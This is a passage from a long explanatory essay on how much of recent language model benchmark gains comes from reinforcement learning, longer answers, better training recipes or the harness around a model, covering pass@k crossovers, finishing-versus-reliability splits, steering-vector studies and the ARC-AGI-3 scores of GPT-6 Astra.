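| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These figures come from one pair of models, and the older model has only one data point per test. Ord also assumes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the starting point for 3.7. If Anthropic made other improvements, they would inflate the first column, so RL's share at equal length would be even smaller. A straight line can't fit scores near 0% or 100%, but Ord found that longer answers still accounted for the larger part of the gain with an S-shaped curve.

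How the Mock AIME gain is split between RL training and longer working also depends on the question. Ord assigns 45 points to length because users pay for the extra tokens with every answer, which makes sense for a study of costs. But the older model could not have gained those points just by writing 30 times as much, because RL taught the newer one to make use of long working. Someone asking what the training achieved could fairly credit it with all 49 points.

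### From o1 to GPT-5

The same kind of plot can compare one reasoning model with the next. If the newer model only wrote more, its scores would lie further along the older model's line. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reports that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. GPT-5 therefore scores higher at equal length, so longer answers can't explain the whole improvement.

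Ord found the same threefold difference between o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained with about ten times as much RL compute as o1. He suggests that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL compute, but this is a guess, since GPT-5 may also have a different base model, and Ord warns that comparisons between public models mix the effects of RL with those of every other improvement.

He argues more broadly that RL compute is a poor substitute for longer answers. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much RL training raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times as many tokens per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. The slope for RL is about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times as many tokens would take roughly 10,000 times as much RL. OpenAI could make such large increases at first because RL had been a tiny part of training.

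Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL's gains come largely with longer answers, but disputes two of Ord's conclusions. The 10,000-fold figure depends on slopes from a few points on a company's chart, and better RL methods can make the slope much steeper. The cost of long answers also falls quickly. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. Although each token cost more, the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Ord's split describes what a gain cost when it was new, and a later model may reach the same score with much shorter answers.

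Greenblatt (2026) raises a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A job that takes a person two hours needs more tokens than one that takes an hour. If the AI's cost per hour of human work replaced stays the same, he argues, the extra tokens reflect a bigger job, and developers could repeat the gain without making AI less competitive with people. This matters more for METR's time horizon, where the tasks get longer, than for Ord's three tests, where the questions stayed the same while the answers grew.

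Greenblatt illustrated his argument with invented data. Ord replied that in METR's results the cost curves of several OpenAI models cross, so the newer model isn't always cheaper for a given horizon. Greenblatt pointed out, and Ord agreed, that those curves show what an agent would have achieved if stopped early, and that an agent told its budget might have worked differently. A plot of score against tokens can therefore mislead if the tester just cuts off long attempts instead of asking the model to be brief.

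### What more training compute still buys

OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day, provide a cleaner test of scale than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared the two at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget. The larger model also gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench.

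Across many models, Ruiloba Portilla found that extra tokens can partly replace training compute. One group needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while a group with ten times the training compute needed about 111,000. The first group therefore used about 14 times as many tokens, although he describes the exchange as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. In every period he examined, more tokens stopped helping past a certain length.

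*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* asks how good a model can get on a given amount of pre-training once developers have done their best with post-training. The researchers collected scores for about 5,000 models and tested about 2,400 more. For each test they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with similar pre-training compute exceed. At 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the curves give:

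| Test | Subject | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Science | 42.4% |

These are the best results in a population of mostly open models, so a better recipe could exceed them.

Post-training matters far more on some of these tests than on others. Base models already score close to the attainable limit on MMLU-Pro but fall well short of it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. The effect of model size also varies by test. By the end of the period studied, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on MATH Level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear lead. If the same holds for closed models, GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5 should be largest in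 mathematics and smallest in broad knowledge.

The researchers also found that three common dimensions captured about 95% of the variation between models across the six scores, but only one rose clearly with pre-training compute. This means that more compute mainly raises the scores together. When a new model gains much more on some tests than on others, that is a hint that something besides scale changed, though the cause could as easily be different pre-training data as post-training.

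In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord suggests that RL's gains might be narrower because it provides much less information per token than pre-training. He estimates that pre-training provides about 3 bits of information for each token the model predicts, on every subject people write about. An RL task marked only as passed or failed provides at most 1 bit, often after more than 10,000 tokens. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord presents the loss of breadth as a hypothesis.

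### Giving old and new models the same training

A newer model may also score higher because its developer trained it on the kind of task in the test. This isn't cheating, since the developer need not have used the test questions themselves, but it makes models hard to compare. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant examples before comparing them.

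Suppose an older and a newer model were pre-trained with equal compute and score 45% and 60% on a test. After both get the same brief training on the kind of task tested, they score 66% and 67%. Nearly all of the newer model's 15-point lead therefore came from something that a little training could supply. If they had instead scored 66% and 80%, the newer model would have an advantage that this training doesn't remove.

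The researchers applied this to MMLU and to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Newer models had scored well above older ones with the same compute, but the lead largely disappeared after equal training. Abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly at a certain scale also appeared more gradually. The models predate o1, so the study didn't test the effect of large-scale reasoning training.

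Later evidence partly supports this. *Prescriptive Scaling* tested whether curves fitted to one period held in the next, between mid-2024 and March 2025, though it did not give its models equal training. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, so the best attainable scores for a given amount of pre-training had barely changed on those tests. In mathematics they kept rising, mostly among models with a lot of compute.

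Leaked questions might have explained some of the progress in mathematics. A check of 90 models found that those released after the AIME 2025 competition scored slightly higher on it than their results on an older mathematics test predicted, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (*p* = 0.15).

A useful test would be to give GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 the same reasoning training and compare them at several token budgets. OpenAI could do this, but outsiders can't without access to the weights. If GPT-4.5 did better, that would mean its larger pre-training run had given it capabilities that its original post-training left unused.

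## What reinforcement learning adds to a fixed base model

Outsiders can't retrain GPT-4.5, but they can download an open-weight base model and a version of it trained further with only reinforcement learning (RL). The two share an architecture and a pre-training run, so RL is the only systematic difference. If the RL model scores higher, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may more reliably solve problems the base model could already solve occasionally.

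### One attempt and many attempts

To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If a model solves a problem with chance *p* on each independent attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model has a 0.3 chance of solving each. After RL, it has a 0.9 chance of solving one and never solves the other.

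| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The RL model is clearly better with one attempt, which is all most users make, but the base model is ahead from two attempts on because it can still solve both problems. The point where the base model overtakes the RL model is called a crossover.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions in almost every comparison when both were given enough attempts at each problem. In mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on automatically checked answers. The RL models solved more problems in one attempt, but the base models overtook them at some point in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva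 test, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The researchers concluded that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more often and adds no new ones.

With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck, so the team read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Of 25 such problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL model. RL also makes a model's answers more alike, but this explains only part of the result. When the researchers raised the randomness of the RL model's output to match the base model's, the RL model still fell behind at large *k*.

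They also tested a distilled model, one that had learned by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. It stayed above its base model over the whole range of attempts. This shows that pass@k can detect an expansion when there is one, which makes the negative result for RL more informative. (Another piece of their evidence is thinner. They report that the base model finds the RL model's solutions quite likely, but they measured this on two problems.)

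Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a mathematical reason for the crossovers. In Liu's account, a language model has a fixed set of strategies and picks one at random for each attempt. RL changes the weights with which it picks them:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(*τf*)

Here *f* is the average success rate of the strategy across all problems, and *τ* is the amount of training. The weights must add up to 1, so one strategy's weight can rise only if another's falls.

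Suppose strategy A solves problems 1 and 2, strategy B solves only problem 3, and the model starts by using each half the time. Training might shift the model to using A 90% of the time and B 10%. Pass@1 then rises from 50% to 63%, because A solves more problems. But pass@10 falls from 99.9% to 88%, because the model now tries B too rarely to solve problem 3 reliably in ten attempts.

Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, every gain in pass@1 makes another problem harder. If the loss falls on the hardest problems, a crossover follows. If one strategy is at least as good as the rest on every problem, RL can favour it without making any problem harder. The theorem can't settle the dispute, though Liu presents it as doing so, because it assumes that RL only reweights existing strategies, which rules out new ability from the start.

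### Finishing, reliability and reach

In most of their tests, Yue and colleagues capped each attempt at 16,384 tokens. An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as wrong however good its reasoning was, so an RL model might score higher just because it has learned to answer sooner. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) measured how much of RL's gain comes from answering sooner.

Yang compared 20 released RL models with the models their developers had started from. Earlier training on reasoning examples had already taught all the starting models to reason at length, so they were not plain base models. Each model made eight attempts at every physics and mathematics problem, at several token budgets.

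The method begins by writing the score as a product:

pass@1 = finishing rate × reliability

The finishing rate is the share of attempts that end within the budget, and reliability is the share of finished attempts that are correct. A change in the score then splits into two terms:

- Finishing: *F* = (finishing rate after RL − finishing rate before) × reliability after RL
- Reliability: *P* = finishing rate before × (reliability after RL − reliability before)

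Suppose RL raises the finishing rate from 60% to 90% and reliability from 70% to 72%. The score goes from 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% to 0.90 × 0.72 = 64.8%, a gain of 22.8 points. Finishing contributes 0.30 × 0.72 = 21.6 points, and reliability contributes 0.60 × 0.02 = 1.2. Someone who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that the model had become much better at reasoning, when it had mainly stopped running out of tokens. (The formulas count the 0.6 points that come from both rates rising together as finishing. Counting them as reliability instead gives 21.0 and 1.8.)

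The third part, reach, covers problems that the starting model apparently could not solve. Let *U* be the set of problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, and *U′* the same set for the RL model. With *n* problems in the test,

reach = (1/*n*) × [sum over *U* of the RL model's pass@1 − sum over *U′* of the starting model's pass@1]

The subtraction corrects for bad luck, since either model can fail all eight attempts at a problem it is able to solve. Suppose a test has 100 problems. The RL model solves four of the problems in *U* half the time, and the starting model solves two of those in *U′* a quarter of the time. Reach is then (4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.25)/100, or 1.5 percentage points. Yang calculates finishing and reliability on the problems outside *U*, and adds the subtracted amount back to reliability so that the three parts sum to the whole change.

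### What the 20 comparisons found

At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their attempts accounted for 82% of the change in score (95% interval, 77 to 86%), counting gains and losses alike. The starting models often ran out of tokens at these budgets, and in physics they finished only 12 to 65% of their attempts.

RL moved the length of answers towards whatever earned the most reward under the token cap used in training, which did not always make them shorter. ProRL v2 was trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens, and its answers came to fit within it. The two Polaris models came to write longer answers, the larger of them under caps of 40,000 tokens and above. In physics, both scored below their starting models at 16,000 tokens, but not at their own training caps. A tester who used only the 16,000-token cap would have reported that RL had made them worse. Yang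 therefore recommends comparing an RL model with its starting model at or above the training cap, and publishing the finishing rate next to the score.

Yang gave the starting models more tokens on the problems where RL had raised both the finishing rate and the score, to test whether those models already knew how to solve the problems but ran out of tokens before finishing.

| Budget at which the problems were chosen | RL model at that budget | Starting model at that budget | Starting model at 64,000 tokens |
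|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 68% | 44% | 80% |
| 8,000 tokens | 65% | 38% | 59% |

So the starting models could solve most of these problems when given up to 16 times the budget. Finishing sooner is still an improvement for a user who pays by the token.

Reliability accounts for more of the gain when tokens are plentiful. For 16 of the 20 RL models, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics attempts at the training cap. Those 16 gained 3.2 points from reliability on average and 0.2 from finishing. The other four gained 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability.

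That last 0.2 is probably too low. When a model starts finishing harder problems, the accuracy of its finished attempts drops, even if it is as accurate as before on each problem. To avoid this, Yang also measured reliability only on problems that both models finish. This changed ProRL v2's reliability term from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 2.3.

To investigate the reliability gains, Yang had a language model read the solutions to 40 problems that the starting model solved in only one to four of eight attempts and the RL model solved more often. On 12 of them, the two models' solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in the grading. On the rest, the language model identified 26 decisive steps, each of which also appeared in at least one of the starting model's attempts. The starting model's failed attempts often contained the step too, but in 17 cases the model did not follow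 it through.

Reach was small for every RL model on all four test sets, never exceeding 2.1 points and averaging 0.3 on the main physics set. At 16,000 tokens, the RL models solved 128 physics problems that their starting models had got wrong in all eight attempts, but there were 153 cases where the starting model solved a problem and the RL model failed every time.

Yang then checked 121 physics problems that only the RL model had solved at that budget. The starting models solved 87 of them with 56 more attempts. Another 22 were no longer solved by the RL model alone when both models tried again, and for 9 the difference was due to the form of the answer, which left 3. Reading 23 more cases at the training caps added 2, so 5 of 144 apparent discoveries held up.

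### How far the result extends

Eighteen of the 20 RL models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the other two have 14 billion and 32 billion, so all are far smaller than a leading commercial model. Of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, four showed more reach in physics than any smaller model, at 0.9 to 1.3 points. Part of this comes from grading, since a more lenient grader cut the 32-billion model's reach from 1.3 points to 0.4. Yang leaves open whether real reach grows with size.

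The choice of starting models also limits the finding. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model's reasoning adds new ability. If so, the starting models had already gained that ability before RL began. RL might add more to a plain base model, though the crossovers in mathematics came from such models and offer little evidence of this.

The definition of reach is also strict. A problem counts only if the starting model finished all eight attempts, so a single unfinished attempt moves it into the other two terms. About a tenth of the RL models' gain came from problems that the starting model never got right but sometimes left unfinished, or about a third where the token cap was tight. Even at 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of those that the RL models had solved. If Yang had counted all these problems as unsolved, ProRL v2's reach would have been 6.7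 points. This change would not have taken any other model's reach past 2 points.

### Training that aims for new problems

ProRL v2 is an exception because its developers trained it for unusually long. The original ProRL paper reports that prolonged RL expands the set of problems a model can solve, and Yang's re-test gives this some support. ProRL v2 accounts for two of the five discoveries that held up. It also solved three problems in at least half its attempts that its starting model had got wrong in all eight, and the reverse never happened. But these numbers are tiny, and across the 16 RL models with a known number of training steps, longer training hardly predicted a wider range of solvable problems.

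Training for longer may not help if the model never stumbles on a correct answer. In GRPO, a common form of RL, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares the reward *r* of each attempt with the group's average:

advantage = (*r* − average of *r*) ÷ (standard deviation of *r* + a tiny constant)

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are 0 and so is every advantage, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show how much this depends on difficulty. For a group of *G* independent attempts, each with success chance *p*, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

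1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*

In eight attempts, a model has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one correct answer to a problem it solves half the time, but a less than 8% chance for a problem it solves once in a hundred tries. The model therefore learns almost nothing during RL from the problems that would extend its ability most.

Their remedy has three steps, which they repeated three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

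1. Let the model try each training problem 256 times, to find the ones it barely solves or never solves.
2. Fine-tune it on 20 to 43 worked solutions to such problems, written by a teacher model.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

On three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed 538 test problems 256 times each. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these.

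Some of those 226 problems would have gone from unsolved to solved without any training, because a second batch of 256 attempts turns up new solutions by luck. The published totals allow a check like Yang's subtraction. The number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350, a drop of 188, so 38 problems must have gone from solved to unsolved. If training had done nothing, about the same number should have moved in each direction, so a ratio of 226 to 38 is hard to explain by luck.

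It is less clear what caused the gain. The model learned from a teacher before each round of RL, and Cai and colleagues report no run with the teacher's solutions alone, so the result doesn't show that RL can do this by itself. Some of the gain may also be finishing. One of the starting models, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model already trained to reason, solved only 15% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in one attempt. Yang's small starting models finished over 90% of their attempts on that test at 16,000 tokens and got at least 85% of those right. A short token limit or trouble with the answer format may have held the DeepSeek model back. (The pass@1 figures need care in any case. For one model on MATH-500, the paper gives 63.9% after the curriculum in one table and 46.1% in another.)

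Cai and colleagues also draw on a controlled study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue of how pre-training, mid-training (an extra stage between pre-training and post-training) and RL interact. It found that RL extended a model's ability when the training problems were at the edge of its competence, hard but still within reach. This agrees with the formula above, since RL can learn only from problems that the model sometimes solves. It also suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences in the problems each team trained on.

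In a small experiment, Yang tried to give an 8-billion-parameter model knowledge it lacked. The model trained on physics problems it almost never solved, with one of five forms of help, such as a hint in the prompt or a teacher's full derivation. Each form of help changed the model's behaviour during training, but none that Yang could evaluate beat plain RL on new problems. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on those problems from 10% to 28% but did not raise it on 293 others. Runs lasted at most 60 updates and most methods were run only once, so the results are weak evidence against a longer curriculum.

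Two released models in the main comparison, QuestA and KnowRL, also had hints or partial solutions in their training prompts. On a harder set of physics problems, they had the most reach of all 20 models, though no more than 1.8 points. KnowRL reuses QuestA's training problems, so the hints or the choice of problems could explain this.

### Whether "never solved in *k* tries" is a fair test

All these studies treat a problem as beyond a model if it fails *k* times in a row. But a model with success chance *p* fails *k* independent attempts with chance (1 − *p*)^*k*, which can be large even when *p* is not zero. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that a run of failures leaves plausible:

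| Failures in a row | Success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

Eight failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a particular problem, which is why most of Yang's apparent discoveries disappeared when rechecked. This error makes RL appear to discover more than it does, so it can't explain the low reach Yang found, although the noise makes small amounts of real reach harder to detect.

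A larger *k* causes the opposite error. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution. At that point every model would count as able to solve every problem, so RL couldn't add anything by definition. Reading the solutions helps, and so does using programming problems, where a guess hardly ever passes all the tests.

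Even with perfect checking, the test can miss an important change. Errors compound over many steps, so a base model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 80% of the time completes only 1.2% of its attempts. If RL raises the per-step rate to 99%, the model completes 82%. The base model would still have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 would show no new ability. But the base model needs 87 attempts per success on average, while the RL-trained model needs about 1.2. The base model's user also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a program with tests but hard for a legal argument.

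The pass@k results are therefore good evidence about where the solutions came from, but they are not a reliable measure of how useful the change is, and they don't determine whether a release is a step change.

### Looking inside the models

Attempts and scores show only what a model writes. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes for each token. Directions in these numbers often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a kind of reasoning step. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

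Judged by their outputs, reasoning models differ from ordinary ones mainly in how often they show certain behaviors. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared five distilled reasoning models with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per answer, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models. They devoted a larger share of those sentences to backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples, but about the same share to plain deduction. Comparing the models' internal features could show whether an ordinary model can already backtrack but seldom does.

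A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features from the activations of two models, so researchers can see which features the models share and which belong to only one. Researchers have used crosscoders to find features specific to chat training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) suggest that the method may miss what reasoning training does. If two models have the same features but one has learned better when to use them, their feature lists may look much the same.

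They therefore tried to rebuild the difference between a base model and its reasoning version out of simple parts:

1. They recorded the reasoning model's activations while it solved problems and averaged them over each sentence. A small network called a sparse autoencoder sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector. This is a list of numbers that, when added to the base model's activations, pushes it towards that kind of step. In symbols, *h′* = *h* + *cv*, where *h* is the activation, *v* the vector and *c* its strength.
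3. They let the base model write the answer while the reasoning model followed along. Where both predicted the same next token, the base model simply continued. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model.

The categories do not seem to be an artifact of the method. When the researchers retrained one of the autoencoders with five different random seeds, 93% of its features matched from one run to the next.

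The result is a hybrid whose weights are still those of the base model. The measure of success is how much of the difference in score it makes up:

gap recovered = (hybrid score − base score) ÷ (reasoning model's score − base score)

If the base model scores 40%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid has recovered 75% of the gap. The averages over three mathematics tests differed sharply by type of training:

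| How the reasoning model was trained | Pairs of models | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| RL only | 4 | about 76% |
| Distillation from a stronger model | 4 | about 11% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples, then RL | 1 | about 20% |

In the RL pairs, Venhoff and colleagues steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens. They used so few vectors, on so few tokens, that the vectors are very unlikely to have supplied the answers. The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning that the base model already has, while distillation adds new ones.

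The 76% doesn't show how well a base model can reason by itself, because the hybrid needs the reasoning model running beside it the whole time to show where to intervene and which step to take. Work by Karan and Du, which Yang cites, gives more direct evidence of that, since they reproduced much of RL's gain with a different way of sampling answers from a base model. Knowing when to doubt a result may also be a large part of what people mean by reasoning ability, in which case RL taught something substantial. The low figure for distilled models could mean that their training created new mechanisms or that the steering vectors just work badly on them. The researchers favour the first explanation because the categories were equally clear for both types of model.

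The pass@k results support the same conclusion. Yue and colleagues counted correct answers and found that distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve, while RL did not. Counting answers has different weaknesses from examining activations, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Both results come mostly from mathematics problems and from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

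Outsiders can't apply either method to a closed model such as GPT-5. Steering requires reading and changing activations while the model runs, and a commercial service returns only text. A pass@k comparison requires only sampled answers, but some must come from the model as it was before RL, which companies rarely offer. Even open weights are not enough unless the developer also releases the starting model or says which one it used.

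## How much of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score came from the software around it

Outsiders can change a closed model's harness, the software around it, while the weights stay the same, but they can't undo its reinforcement learning. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, changed the harness for GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI launched the model in early September 2026. On ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that Astra replaced, had scored 7.8% in July.

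### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, describes a set of turn-based games with no explanation of the rules or the goal. A player has to try actions to learn how the game responds, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The games require no language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, as well as on how many levels it completes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model that forgets what it has learned therefore loses points on the levels it fails and on those it completes slowly. (The typical person doesn't score 100% either. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.)

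Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps a second, "semi-private" set for its official scores.

### What the model remembers between moves

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness managed the model's memory in July:

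- After each action, it discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them.
- Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages.

If each turn adds 5,000 characters, the history holds 35 turns. On the 36th, the model no longer has access to the first, where it may have learned what a button does.

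The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it kept the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Difference in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
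|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra's lowest score with the Provider Adapter is 34 points above its highest with the Standard harness. Raising reasoning effort from low to max added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than 1 with the Provider Adapter.

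In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to none, so the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still added 61.5 points. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the conversation, may therefore matter more than the preserved reasoning. ARC Prize changed both features together, and OpenAI's July experiment also gives only their combined effect. Testing each feature alone would settle this. ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once, so some of the smaller differences in the table, and perhaps the dip at low effort, could be due to chance.

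### Old and new models in old and new harnesses

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison changes the model and the harness at once. To separate them, a tester can use a crossed design, which runs each model in each harness. Here is an invented example:

| | Old harness | New harness |
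|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 45 |
| New model | 60 | 95 |

The total gain is 65 points. In the old harness, the new model adds 60 − 30 = 30 points. In the new harness, it adds 95 − 45 = 50. The new harness likewise adds 15 points to the old model but 35 to the new one. Both pairs differ by the same amount:

combination = 95 − 60 − 45 + 30 = 20

So changing the model alone adds 30 points, changing the harness alone adds 15, and changing both adds a further 20 on top of those gains. The extra 20 could arise if the new model makes much better use of a long memory than the old one does. Splitting them equally would credit the model with 40 points and the harness with 25, but an equal split is only a convention.

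The number of points attributed to combining the new harness with the new model also depends on whether gains are added or multiplied. If they are multiplied, the harness multiplies the score by 1.5 and the model multiplies it by 2, so the predicted final score is 30 × 1.5 × 2 = 90. That leaves only 5 points to attribute to the combination.

One of the four official scores for Astra and Sol is missing. On 22 November, ARC Prize's *Results* page still listed Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at their July scores, so ARC Prize had apparently not rerun either model in the Provider Adapter. The closest substitute is OpenAI's own experiment with Sol on the public games, which used the same two memory features. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

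That experiment gives a rough estimate of the missing score. Sol would score about 33% on the semi-private games if the memory features added 25 points there too, or about 22% if they multiplied its score by 2.9.

| Part of the 92-point gain | If the features add 25 points | If they multiply by 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| New model alone | 55 | 55 |
| New harness alone | 25 | 15 |
| Combination | 12 | 22 |

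Under either assumption, the new model alone accounts for about 60% of the gain. This figure relies on a company's test of its own product on a different set of games, so the last two rows are rough estimates. The 55 points are much more reliable because they come from two official scores in the Standard harness.

The answer depends on the choice of new harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 on 25 games, in a harness that let the model write and run code and search a log of everything that had happened. TNW reports that Nvidia also built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. Agno, a software company, lists four runs of Sol that scored between 94.8% and 100% on the public games. Because the July models already score so close to the maximum in such harnesses, Astra could add almost nothing.

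Those scores come mostly from the companies that built the software, and developers can adjust a harness to public games as they go. The sets of games are also easy to mix up. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3%, which comes from the public games and OpenAI's set-up, with Opus 5's official score of 30.2%.

### Astra and the earlier trend

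ARC Prize calls Astra a noticeable "step-function change" in capability but doesn't claim that it is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its president, Greg Kamradt, also calls the model a "meaningful step change" in OpenAI's launch post. Whether Astra was a step change in the sense of beating the earlier trend depends on the harness and the scale.

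The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March. Sol set a record of 7.8% on 9 July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model 30.16% on 24 July. If we count the record as 1% on 27 March, the date of the paper, it rose 29 points in 119 days. At that rate it would have gained another 10 points and reached 40% by 2 September, the date ARC Prize lists for Astra. Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is about 23 points higher, or about three months ahead of the trend.

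The result is different on the logistic scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which converts a score *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, the record rises from −4.60 in March to −0.84 in July. Another 40 days at the same rate would take it to 0.42, or a score of about 60%, which makes Astra in the Standard harness a refinement. A starting score below 1% would make the predicted score even higher.

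Neither calculation deserves much weight, because the trend has very few data points and the record jumped from 7.8% to 30.16% in 15 days. Anthropic's model also had only one run, at high effort, because the testing window was short. More effort might have raised its score and narrowed Astra's lead.

ARC Prize also notes that Astra was efficient, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Those figures come from the Provider Adapter, so they describe Astra with its memory features on. In OpenAI's post, Kamradt said the model had effectively reached human parity, but didn't mention the harness.

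### Models trained for one harness

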